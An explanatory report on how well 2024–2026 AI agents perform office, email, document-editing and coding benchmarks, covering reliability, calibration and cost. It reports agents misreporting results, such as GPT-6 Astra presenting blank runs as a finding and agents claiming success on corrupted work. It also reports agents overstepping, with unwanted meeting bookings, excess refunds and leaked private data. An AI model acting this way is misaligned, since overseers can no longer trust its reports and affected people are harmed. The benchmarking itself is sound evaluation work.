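Styles and Miller conclude that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways", but their own results contradict this. Fable 5 failed 16 of 690 tasks (2.3%) and made a wrong change in 13 (1.9%). Since a wrong change always counts as a failure, about 81% of Fable 5's failures were harmful by the benchmark's definition. GPT-4 failed 57% of tasks and made a wrong change in 26%, so about 46% of its failures were harmful.

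| Model | Completion rate | Side effects | Share of failures with a side effect | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 43% | 26% | 46% | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | 58% | $307 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | 49% | $68 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | 73% | $3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | 57% | $22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0% | 3.0% | 38% | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 76% | $206 |
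| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 66% | $182 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 83% | $355 |

There is no sign that failures become less harmful as models improve, although Gemini 3.5 Flash is a clear exception and Fable 5's share is imprecise because it is based on only 16 failures. GPT-4's formatting errors changed nothing. Current models seldom make such errors, so their failures are usually wrong actions based on a misinterpretation.

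Styles and Miller describe one failure in which a user suspects that a colleague, Dmitri, has overdue tasks and asks the agent to book a half-hour meeting tomorrow if he does. Dmitri had two tasks due today but none overdue, and the agent booked the meeting anyway. The grader counts this as harmful, although some managers would have been happy with it.

Another task was to check whether the number of engaged users had grown more than average session duration and, if so, to create a task for a colleague named Kofi and book a meeting. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the percentage growth in users with the session duration itself, decided that the condition was false and did nothing. The grader counts that error as harmless because the databases didn't change, but Kofi never gets the task. The benchmark labels an error "harmful" if the agent did something wrong and "harmless" if it left something undone,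 though either can be the more serious mistake.

Costs have changed as much as accuracy. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, now does better than GPT-4 for about a hundredth of the price. But its side-effect rate, 21.4%, is close to GPT-4 Turbo's.

A company that pays $64 more per thousand tasks for Gemini 3.5 Flash avoids about 184 wrong changes, at 35 cents each. Switching from Gemini to Fable 5 costs another $288 per thousand tasks and avoids 11 more wrong changes, at about $26 each. That is a low price per mistake if the agent writes to customers, but poor value if the worst it can do is add an unnecessary calendar entry. Styles and Miller's cost estimates leave out the discount that providers give for repeated text, so the real costs are probably lower.

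### Had the models seen the answers?

WorkBench's tasks and answers have been on the public web since 2024, so any model trained since then may have read them. There is no private set of tasks for comparison. Styles and Miller say they cannot cleanly separate ability from memory, and they treat the improvement in scores as an upper limit on the real gain in ability.

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers, has some evidence of how much practising on public test tasks might raise models' scores. It wrote new tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, and kept them private. Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks and 65.3% on Mercor's. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell further, from 85.2% to 57.8%. Of the five models tested, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones, as one would expect if the others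 had benefited more from practising on the public set. However, the new tasks may simply be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are out of date.

Even if Fable 5's WorkBench score were inflated by 27 points, the largest drop of the five, its corrected score would be about 71%, still slightly above the best GPT-4-class result. GPT-5.1's result is also some evidence against a large effect. The model came out long after OpenAI could have collected the answers, yet it completed only 60% of the tasks, fewer than GPT-4o.

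The benchmark's simplicity is a bigger limitation. A real inbox holds thousands of old messages and plenty of spam, and a real calendar goes back years. Real requests usually don't have a single correct outcome that a program can check.

### Longer jobs in simulated companies

In July, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a harder test called EnterpriseOps-Gym. Its tasks cover eight areas of business, including human resources, IT support and customer service, and take many steps across connected systems. Like WorkBench, the test grades the final state of the databases, not the steps the agent took. Fable 5 came first with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and GPT-5.5 with 47%.

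Job length alone doesn't explain why Fable 5's score drops from 98% on WorkBench to 51% on EnterpriseOps-Gym. If it did, each job would be equivalent to about 29 WorkBench tasks, because a model with a 97.7% chance of completing each task would complete all 29 about half the time. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scores almost the same as Fable 5 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, although it completed only 92% of WorkBench and so failed more than three times as often there. The same calculation for Gemini gives a job of only about eight tasks, and at that length Fable 5 would have completed about 82% of the jobs. EnterpriseOps-Gym must therefore contain difficulties that WorkBench doesn't, and Fable 5's advantage on simple tasks hardly helps with them.

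TheAgentCompany, from Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a firm in which AI agents have roles such as financial analyst or software engineer and contact simulated co-workers on a separate platform (TechCentral.ie, *AI fails as autonomous employee in simulated company experiment*, 2026). GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% in 2025.

GPT-4o completed 69% of WorkBench's tasks but only about one in twelve of these tasks, so WorkBench greatly overstates how well a GPT-4-class model handles general office work.

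The results are much weaker evidence about current agents. Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You’ll Never Hire* reports that one agent in the study failed because it couldn't work out how to close a pop-up box covering the information it needed. Models have become much better at operating a screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

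### Why EmailBench's scores are so low

The 2023 forecasts centred on email, so a test devoted to it should be especially informative. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), built at Microsoft, uses a fictional mailbox with 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and ten to-do items, all loosely inspired by the published emails of the failed energy company Enron. Eight model set-ups, given 46 tools, attempted each of 206 tasks once. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of them.

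Almost none of the failures came from broken tool calls. Sonnet made 1,170 calls, and 99.7% ran without an error. In one successful task, it used ten calls to create a Projects folder with three subfolders, search for messages about each project and move them to the right place. It passed eight of the nine tasks about folders and 11 of the 15 that involved writing messages. But it passed only two of the 12 that involved changing the calendar and three of the 17 that required coordinating a longer sequence of work.

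A company that monitors an agent like this by counting error messages will miss most of its mistakes.

The 33.5% is a poor guide to how well agents handle email because the test has serious faults. The mailbox doesn't update properly when the agent changes it, so a message the agent has filed still appears when it lists the inbox. In one failed task, the agent had to sort unread mail into folders. It moved the first messages, listed the inbox again, created the same three folders a second time and carried on until it ran out of turns. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this was due to bad planning and how much to the mailbox not updating properly.

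Another 54 tasks either needed tools that the agents didn't have or referred to a user whose mailbox wasn't in the test. Removing these faulty tasks unexpectedly lowers the scores. Sonnet passed 48.1% of them and only 28.3% of the sound ones. Lenient marking is a likely reason, since an AI judge was the only grader for 43% of the faulty tasks and 13% of the others. For the remaining tasks, a program also checked the result. Sonnet also passed fewer of the tasks labelled basic (12%) than of those labelled complex (24%), which is hard to explain if the test measures ability.

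The other models' scores look odd too. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of WorkBench and o3 completed 77.4%, but they scored 27.7% and 22.3% on EmailBench. When models of such different ability get such similar low scores, something other than ability is probably limiting them. GPT-5 failed 71 of the tasks without calling any tools, and the researchers don't know whether it was refusing, reporting that a tool was missing or guessing.

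### Assignments written by professionals

Several tests from 2026 use assignments written by people in the relevant jobs. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which Mercor published in January, has 480 tasks from investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works with files and tools across several applications. The best of eight agents, running Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt.

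Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 300 experts, is broader. The College Fix reports that it has over 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives the first results, from July. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's own coding harness, scored 24.0%, and Fable 5 scored 22.0%. Many models completed none of the hardest tasks. The two tests' top scores are both 24% by coincidence, and the match doesn't mean that progress stopped between January and July.

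Newer models have scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, but the published comparison doesn't show how many more jobs they finish. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 more than Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of Fable 5.2's cost per task. Because the scores give partial credit for unfinished work, a five-point gain could come from completing more tasks or from getting a little further on tasks that still fail. The comparison also covers only 122 tasks, and 113 for Fable 5.2, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had taken over.

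The lowest scores come from a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks, which The Decoder covered in August in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The top-scoring model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks, and no model scored above 50% on 31 of them. The weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work. The stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

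This kind of failure is worrying for an employer because the work looks finished. Whoever checks it also has to go back to the sources, so the agent hasn't saved them much time.

Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on this test, compared with 36 cents on WorkBench, which is a crude sign of how much bigger this test's tasks are.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a February 2026 test in which Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents three tasks that people at Epoch had already done, most of them his own. The agents failed all three. Ho forecast that by the end of the decade they would no longer fail them all.

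In October, Epoch published a larger trial with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help.

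Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They stress that this is a failing score. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier criteria, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation.

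In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without any answer. It then reported these blank results as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher seeing so many blanks would first suspect the set-up.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much into its graphic. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same brief. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

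This is the closest anyone has come to testing Aschenbrenner's new-hire argument on real work. The models had the context a new employee would get from reading the company's documents, and they were far stronger than GPT-4, but they still fell short of Epoch's standard, mostly on judgement. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because a new employee can ask questions, show someone a first draft and try again. A new employee's first attempt, made without speaking to anyone, might not meet that standard either.

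The 65% average also leaves out work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

The next generation of models also fell short. In November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, though they included the two highest scorers on Epoch's own index of general ability. Epoch is a small research organisation, and much of its work involves more taste and judgement than answering customers or updating records, so the results are a better guide to the work of analysts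 than to that of support staff.

### Why does one model score both 98% and 3%?

Four of these tests used the same model, Claude Fable 5, in the summer of 2026, so differences between models can't explain the gaps between its scores.

| Test | The agent's job | What counts as success | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | Short requests with one right outcome | The databases match the answer exactly | 97.7% |
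| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Many steps across connected business systems | The databases end in the right state | 51% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional assignments from 55 occupations | The whole assignment passes | 22% |
| The 91 knowledge-work tasks | Work that draws on many files | The agent solves the task fully | 3% |

Much of the range arises because some scores count only complete successes. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. On average it will meet 90% of them, but it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise that agent as 90% accurate even though about seven in eight of its reports would miss at least one requirement. Epoch's 65% is the average share of requirements met, and the same work would score zero if only complete successes counted.

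WorkBench tasks rarely have that many requirements, and the request nearly always states them. Professional work often includes finding out what the requirements are. For example, an analyst is expected to check, without being told, whether a fifth of the results are blank for some mundane reason. A model can follow instructions almost perfectly and still miss unstated requirements, which would explain why Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score far apart on WorkBench but close together on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

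These scores depend on the harness as well as the model. WorkBench supplies 26 well-described tools that always work, whereas an agent on a real computer may have to navigate several unfamiliar programs. A company with a worse set-up should therefore expect worse results from the same model.

A single job can contain both kinds of work. In the invented complaint about missing invoices, the agent has to find the open ticket and address the reply to the right customer. These steps are much like WorkBench tasks, and a good agent from 2026 should rarely get them wrong. The agent also has to decide what the firm owes a customer whose accountant has already filed the wrong figures, which is more like the work at Epoch. The request doesn't include criteria for a good answer, and a polite, well-written reply could easily promise too much or too little.

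## Do agents succeed every time, and do they know when they have failed?

The best agents of late 2026 still pass some tasks on one attempt and fail them on the next, and their stated confidence is often a poor guide to which attempts failed. An average score therefore doesn't show whether a company can leave an agent to work alone.

Suppose two support agents each answer 60% of customers' questions correctly. The first is always right about invoices and passwords and always wrong about refunds. The second is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. The company can give the first agent the invoice and password questions and send refund questions to a person, but it can't safely leave any kind of question to the second agent.

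### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University split reliability into four parts. They took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers consider how much harm a failure does as well as how often it happens.

Consistency is whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, through similar steps and at a similar cost. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool times out, a database changes its date format or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

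To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each of T tasks several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the score is

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, at 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five tasks and five runs of each, an agent that passes three tasks every time and fails the other two every time scores 1. An agent that passes each task in three of its five runs scores 0.04, although it has the same average pass rate. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in this calculation, so consistency figures quoted from it may differ.

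Calibration compares confidence with results. After each task, the agent rates from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it succeeded, and the researchers group the tasks by that rating:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in a group, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the share of the group that succeeded and c_b is the group's average confidence. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 80 tasks and succeeds on 70% of them. On another 20 tasks, it is 50% confident and succeeds on 40%. Its score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 0.82.

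The safety score multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

R_saf = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in each task counts. If an agent breaks a rule in ten tasks out of 100, eight times at 0.25 and twice at 1, the average severity in those ten tasks is 0.4 and the score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96.

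An agent would also score 0.96 with 16 minor violations and no serious ones, or with four serious violations and no minor ones. Most companies would prefer an agent that misfiles 16 documents to one that deletes four shared folders. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. But their safety score is also an average, so it can hide them too.

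### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, calculations and reading files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which the agent deals with an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

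Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user, made tool calls fail at random 20% of the time, and renamed fields in the data.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in a different order each time, and the cost of a task could vary a lot between runs.

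Most models coped well with failed tools and renamed fields, though the injected faults were fairly simple. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different search.

Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a mistake with money, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. Most violations were rated low or moderate in severity, but the scale is lenient. GPT-4o graded the errors from 0 to 10 and was instructed to give exposed personal data a 6 to 8, a range labelled "high". The safety formula counts that range as medium, at half the weight of the worst errors.

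One reason to think the study understates progress on consistency is that its formula gives a perfect score to a model that fails a task every time. If an older model always fails a task and a better one passes it three times in five, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

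The second is that the models ran with different settings. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran with their normal settings, and more of the recent models are reasoning models. Some of the recent models' inconsistency may come from randomness that the researchers had switched off in the older ones.

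The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It used two tests, each with one harness, and an AI judge to assess safety. Its newest model is from May 2026, so it can't show whether the models released that autumn are more consistent.

### Confidence that doesn't point to the mistakes

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer whom its chatbot had wrongly told that he could buy a full-price ticket to a family funeral and claim the discount afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues use the case to show why predictability matters. If the chatbot had given any sign that it was unsure, the customer could have asked someone else.

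Calibration has improved since then. Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while recent ones, particularly the Claude models, give confidence estimates much closer to their actual success rates.

Finding an agent's mistakes also requires discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident on the tasks that went well than on those that went badly. An agent that says "70%" after every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a manager with time to check a third of its work can't tell which third to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. τ-bench's simulated customers reply to the agent, which may give it a clue that something is wrong. A web search or a company's old contract record gives no such feedback. In the simulated financial-technology company, the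 best agents of 2026 picked the wrong record and never said they were unsure.

The timing of the confidence rating also matters. The Princeton agents rated their confidence after finishing, when a real agent would already have issued the refund. A harness could ask for the rating before the agent does anything irreversible, but the agent would then have less evidence to base it on.

Agents can also fail to notice that a job needs a different approach. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts multi-stage analysis tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. The best agent made every decision correctly on all three attempts at two of the 18 "divert" tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did so on none. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the "stop" tasks, where it either succeeded on all three attempts at a given task or failed on all three.

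### Three attempts at the same task

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026. Its 100 tasks are based on more than ten million requests that people made to personal AI assistants. Many are personal errands, but some resemble office work, such as reconciling freight charges. The agent typically gets a two- or three-sentence request and a folder of nearly 200 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and out-of-date records. It passes a task only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

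The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination. GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks (pass@3) and all three on 48.8% (pass^3).

If each attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) would be 1 − 0.375³, or 94.7%, and the chance of three successes (pass^3) would be 0.625³, or 24.4%. In Astra's actual results, far more tasks succeeded on all three attempts, and far more failed on all three, than these figures imply. The three published figures are enough to work out the share of tasks with zero, one, two or three successes.

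| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

So Astra's failures cluster on particular tasks. It passes about half of the tasks every time, fails a quarter every time, and passes the remaining quarter only some of the time. Astra is much more like the first support agent in the example above than the second.

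Retries are less useful because failures cluster. The table implies that after Astra has failed a task once, a second attempt succeeds only 23% of the time, and at least one of two more attempts succeeds 34% of the time. Someone also has to notice that the first attempt failed. A programmer can run tests, but an employee who receives a plausible summary of freight charges would have to check it against the invoices.

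Running the agent three times and taking the majority result hardly helps either. Astra was right at least twice in 63.6% of cases, about one percentage point more than with a single attempt, and three attempts cost three times as much.

Clustering does make trial runs useful for choosing what to delegate, though. After one success on a task, the chance that Astra's next attempt succeeds is 86%, and after two successes it is 91%. A company could try an agent several times on each of its routine jobs, hand over those it always gets right and keep the rest. ShellBench repeated identical tasks, but real jobs change from month to month, so the trials should include different customers, files and wordings. Even after two successes, about one attempt in eleven still fails, which is acceptable for drafts but not for refunds that nobody checks.

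### What counted as a failure

Astra's 62.5% pass rate understates how useful it is. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that decided the choice. Across all models, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name the required files. When the researchers dropped the criteria about naming sources and handling out-of-date information, Astra's pass rate rose to 74.7%.

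The grading is also noisy. When GPT-6.1 Sol, the AI judge, graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading may therefore explain some of the tasks that Astra seems to pass only sometimes. The judge can also be too strict. People who rechecked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. If the judge wrongly failed a task every time, the task would look impossible.

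Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% broke a safety criterion, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic. The figure for Astra was 6.5%. On the freight task, 40% of submissions across all models recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

In ShellBench, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, while the choice of harness, the software around the model, explained 0.4%. The gap is partly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, but even among the top five the shares were 66% and 17%. In the simulated financial-technology company, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly until its harness let it write and run code, which agents in ShellBench can do through a terminal. A good model can do badly if its harness lacks an essential tool, but replacing one adequate harness with another seems to change little.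 The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the ShellBench study, makes one of the five harnesses tested, though that harness had no real advantage in the results.

### Will better models solve this by themselves?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from ability because today's agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that reliability would follow from ability in a perfect model, since it would be consistent by definition and its full confidence would always be justified.

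The objection holds better for some jobs than for others. By the Princeton formula, an agent with average accuracy a must have a consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 98% accuracy, roughly what Claude Fable 5 achieves on WorkBench's short office requests, that minimum is 0.92, so a separate test of consistency adds little. At Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench, the minimum is 0.06, so you can infer almost nothing about consistency from the average. Even at 98%, someone still has to measure safety, because the remaining 2% could be minor failures such as typing errors or serious ones such as leaked salaries.

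In ShellBench, two models with nearly equal accuracy differed modestly in consistency. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 47.4% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0%, but Muse passed all three attempts 26.0% of the time and Opus 29.4%. Stronger models are also more consistent. Astra's rate of passing all three attempts is 78% of its single-attempt rate, compared with 45% for GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model in the test.

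Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* compares 28 models on simulated jobs in areas such as logistics, airlines and bank HR. Toloka, which offers to test companies' own workflows, ran each model five times on every task. Fable 5 did best, passing 57.8% of the tasks on all five runs. It always passed 45% of the tasks that Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, passed only some of the time, but only 7% of the tasks that Opus always failed.

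Toloka's conclusion that the problem is comprehension, not capability, and that the next model won't fix it goes too far, since understanding a policy is itself a capability and 7% is the gain from a single release. Tasks that a model always fails are presumably harder than those it sometimes passes, so progress on them should be slower. But gains add up over several releases, and Fable 5 probably completes many WorkBench tasks that GPT-4 would have failed every time. A company with a deadline still shouldn't count on the next release to handle a job that the current one never gets right.

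In Toloka's data, when a model passed a task on some runs and failed it on others, the failures shared the same error 74.5% of the time, against 32.4% if they had been unrelated. When two models from different companies failed the same task, they had at least one error in common 71% of the time, against an expected 30%. Checking one company's model with another's will therefore catch fewer errors than it would if their failures were independent.

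Among wrong decisions where the agent did either too much or too little, 63% involved doing too little, such as not passing an urgent case to a manager. For Fable 5, the figure was 67%. This is reassuring for a company worried about agents doing too much, but these mistakes are hard to spot because a log of the agent's actions doesn't show what it failed to do. Fable 5 correctly filled in 96% of simple fields, such as dates and amounts, but only 76% of fields that required applying a policy.

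In the invented complaint about missing invoices, the agent might repeatedly fail to tell a manager that the customer's accountant had filed the wrong figures. If asked to try again, it would probably write another polite reply and still not tell the manager.

### Twenty edits to one document

Small failures matter more when an agent keeps working on the same file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code.

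The Microsoft researchers paired each edit with its reverse, so they didn't need an answer key. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. A program written for each field compares the result with the original and ignores harmless differences, such as 200 grams becoming 0.2 kilograms. Each test had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and the model also received several related documents that it didn't need.

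| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Tests with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end. The scoring programs give more weight to important content, so this doesn't mean they lost a quarter of the words. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%.

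Large failures, defined as round trips that lowered the score by at least ten percentage points, were rare but accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Between them, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Half of Opus 4.6's tests had no large failure, so its average of 73% doesn't describe a typical document.

These failures also cluster. GPT-5.4 had a large failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of tests. If every round trip carried the same independent risk, 78% of tests would have had one by the tenth, but only 55% did. Some documents and edits are evidently much riskier than others, although further large failures may also be less likely in a damaged document because it has less intact content left.

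Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to catch than deletions, because a reader may notice a missing page of accounts but not a changed amount.

Results varied widely by type of work. In Python, 17 of the 19 models preserved the code almost perfectly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard for delegation, a score of at least 98% after 20 edits, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Ordinary business documents such as earnings statements were among the harder ones. Models also did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, so retrieving irrelevant files can harm an agent's editing even when it has also found the right one.

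The results suggest that GPT-4 needed more than better software. GPT-4o, a GPT-4-class model, lost more than half the score in a single round trip. Laban and colleagues gave four later OpenAI models a simple harness for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse with it, by an average of six percentage points. A more specialised harness might have helped, but in this test the largest gain by far came from using newer models.

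After the paper attracted attention, the researchers wrote in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the test was a deliberate stress test. They said their simple harness didn't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with checks, specialised tools and human oversight. This is reasonable, since few people have an assistant reorganise a document 20 times without looking at it. But Microsoft sells these products, and the post gives no figures for how much these measures help.

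### Newer models and Word files

The newest model in that study, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026. *WordEval* (2026) examines how later models edit Microsoft Word files, and its results for Claude Opus 5 are more encouraging. In 59 of the 83 cases that Opus 5 failed, it produced a usable document that contained an error. In most of these, an element had the wrong setting, such as the wrong style of footnote number, or the wrong structure. Only five involved a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had requested.

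Other models often failed to deliver a usable file, though a company will at least notice when the file is missing. GPT-5.6's document was missing or invalid in 18.4% of all cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced no document in 41.7%.

*WordEval* scores each case separately, so it doesn't show whether damage still builds up over 20 edits. *DocOps* (2026), a test of longer jobs on office documents, suggests that this was still a problem in mid-2026. Agents made edits that looked right on their own, but they lost track of the rest of the file and left pages in the wrong order or broke a spreadsheet's formulas. Many reread their work afterwards without checking the task's specific requirements.

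Some of those checks don't need an AI. If an agent reorganises a ledger, ordinary software can check that the number of entries and the total are the same as before. That would catch a deleted payment or a changed amount even when the agent reports success.

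## Are agents' pull requests good enough to merge?

Of the actions that agents were forecast to take, proposing changes to programs is the one they have performed most often in public. AIDev, a research dataset, has recorded 2.7 million of these proposals, called pull requests, by coding agents on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, merge between about 40% and 85% of them, depending on the tool and on which pull requests a study counts. But a merge is weak evidence of quality, and on a stricter test the best model of November 2026 scores 49%.

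### How SWE-bench lost its value

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 reported problems in open-source projects that developers have since fixed. As Epoch AI explains, the model gets the code from before the fix and the description of the problem, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and should now pass. The second set passed before and should still pass, which shows that the model hasn't broken anything else. In the invented complaint about missing invoices, a test with an invoice dated 31 October would be in the first set, and a test of mid-month exports would be in the second.

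Aschenbrenner noted that GPT-4 solved only about 2% of SWE-bench problems unaided. Some of the problems turned out to be impossible, so OpenAI released a human-checked version, SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped using that version too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company audited 27.6% of the problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

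Together, these percentages mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark had faulty tests. A model that wrote a working solution every time but never guessed what the faulty tests required would score about 84% at most. So a score of 80.9% left little room for improvement, and a much higher score might mean that the model had memorized the original fixes. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were flawed.

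The tests could be too lenient as well as too strict. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. If that share holds generally, an agent that scores 60% writes a mergeable change about 30% of the time.

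The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR also points out that, unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after a review. That makes the comparison unfair to them, but each round of revision takes a maintainer's time.

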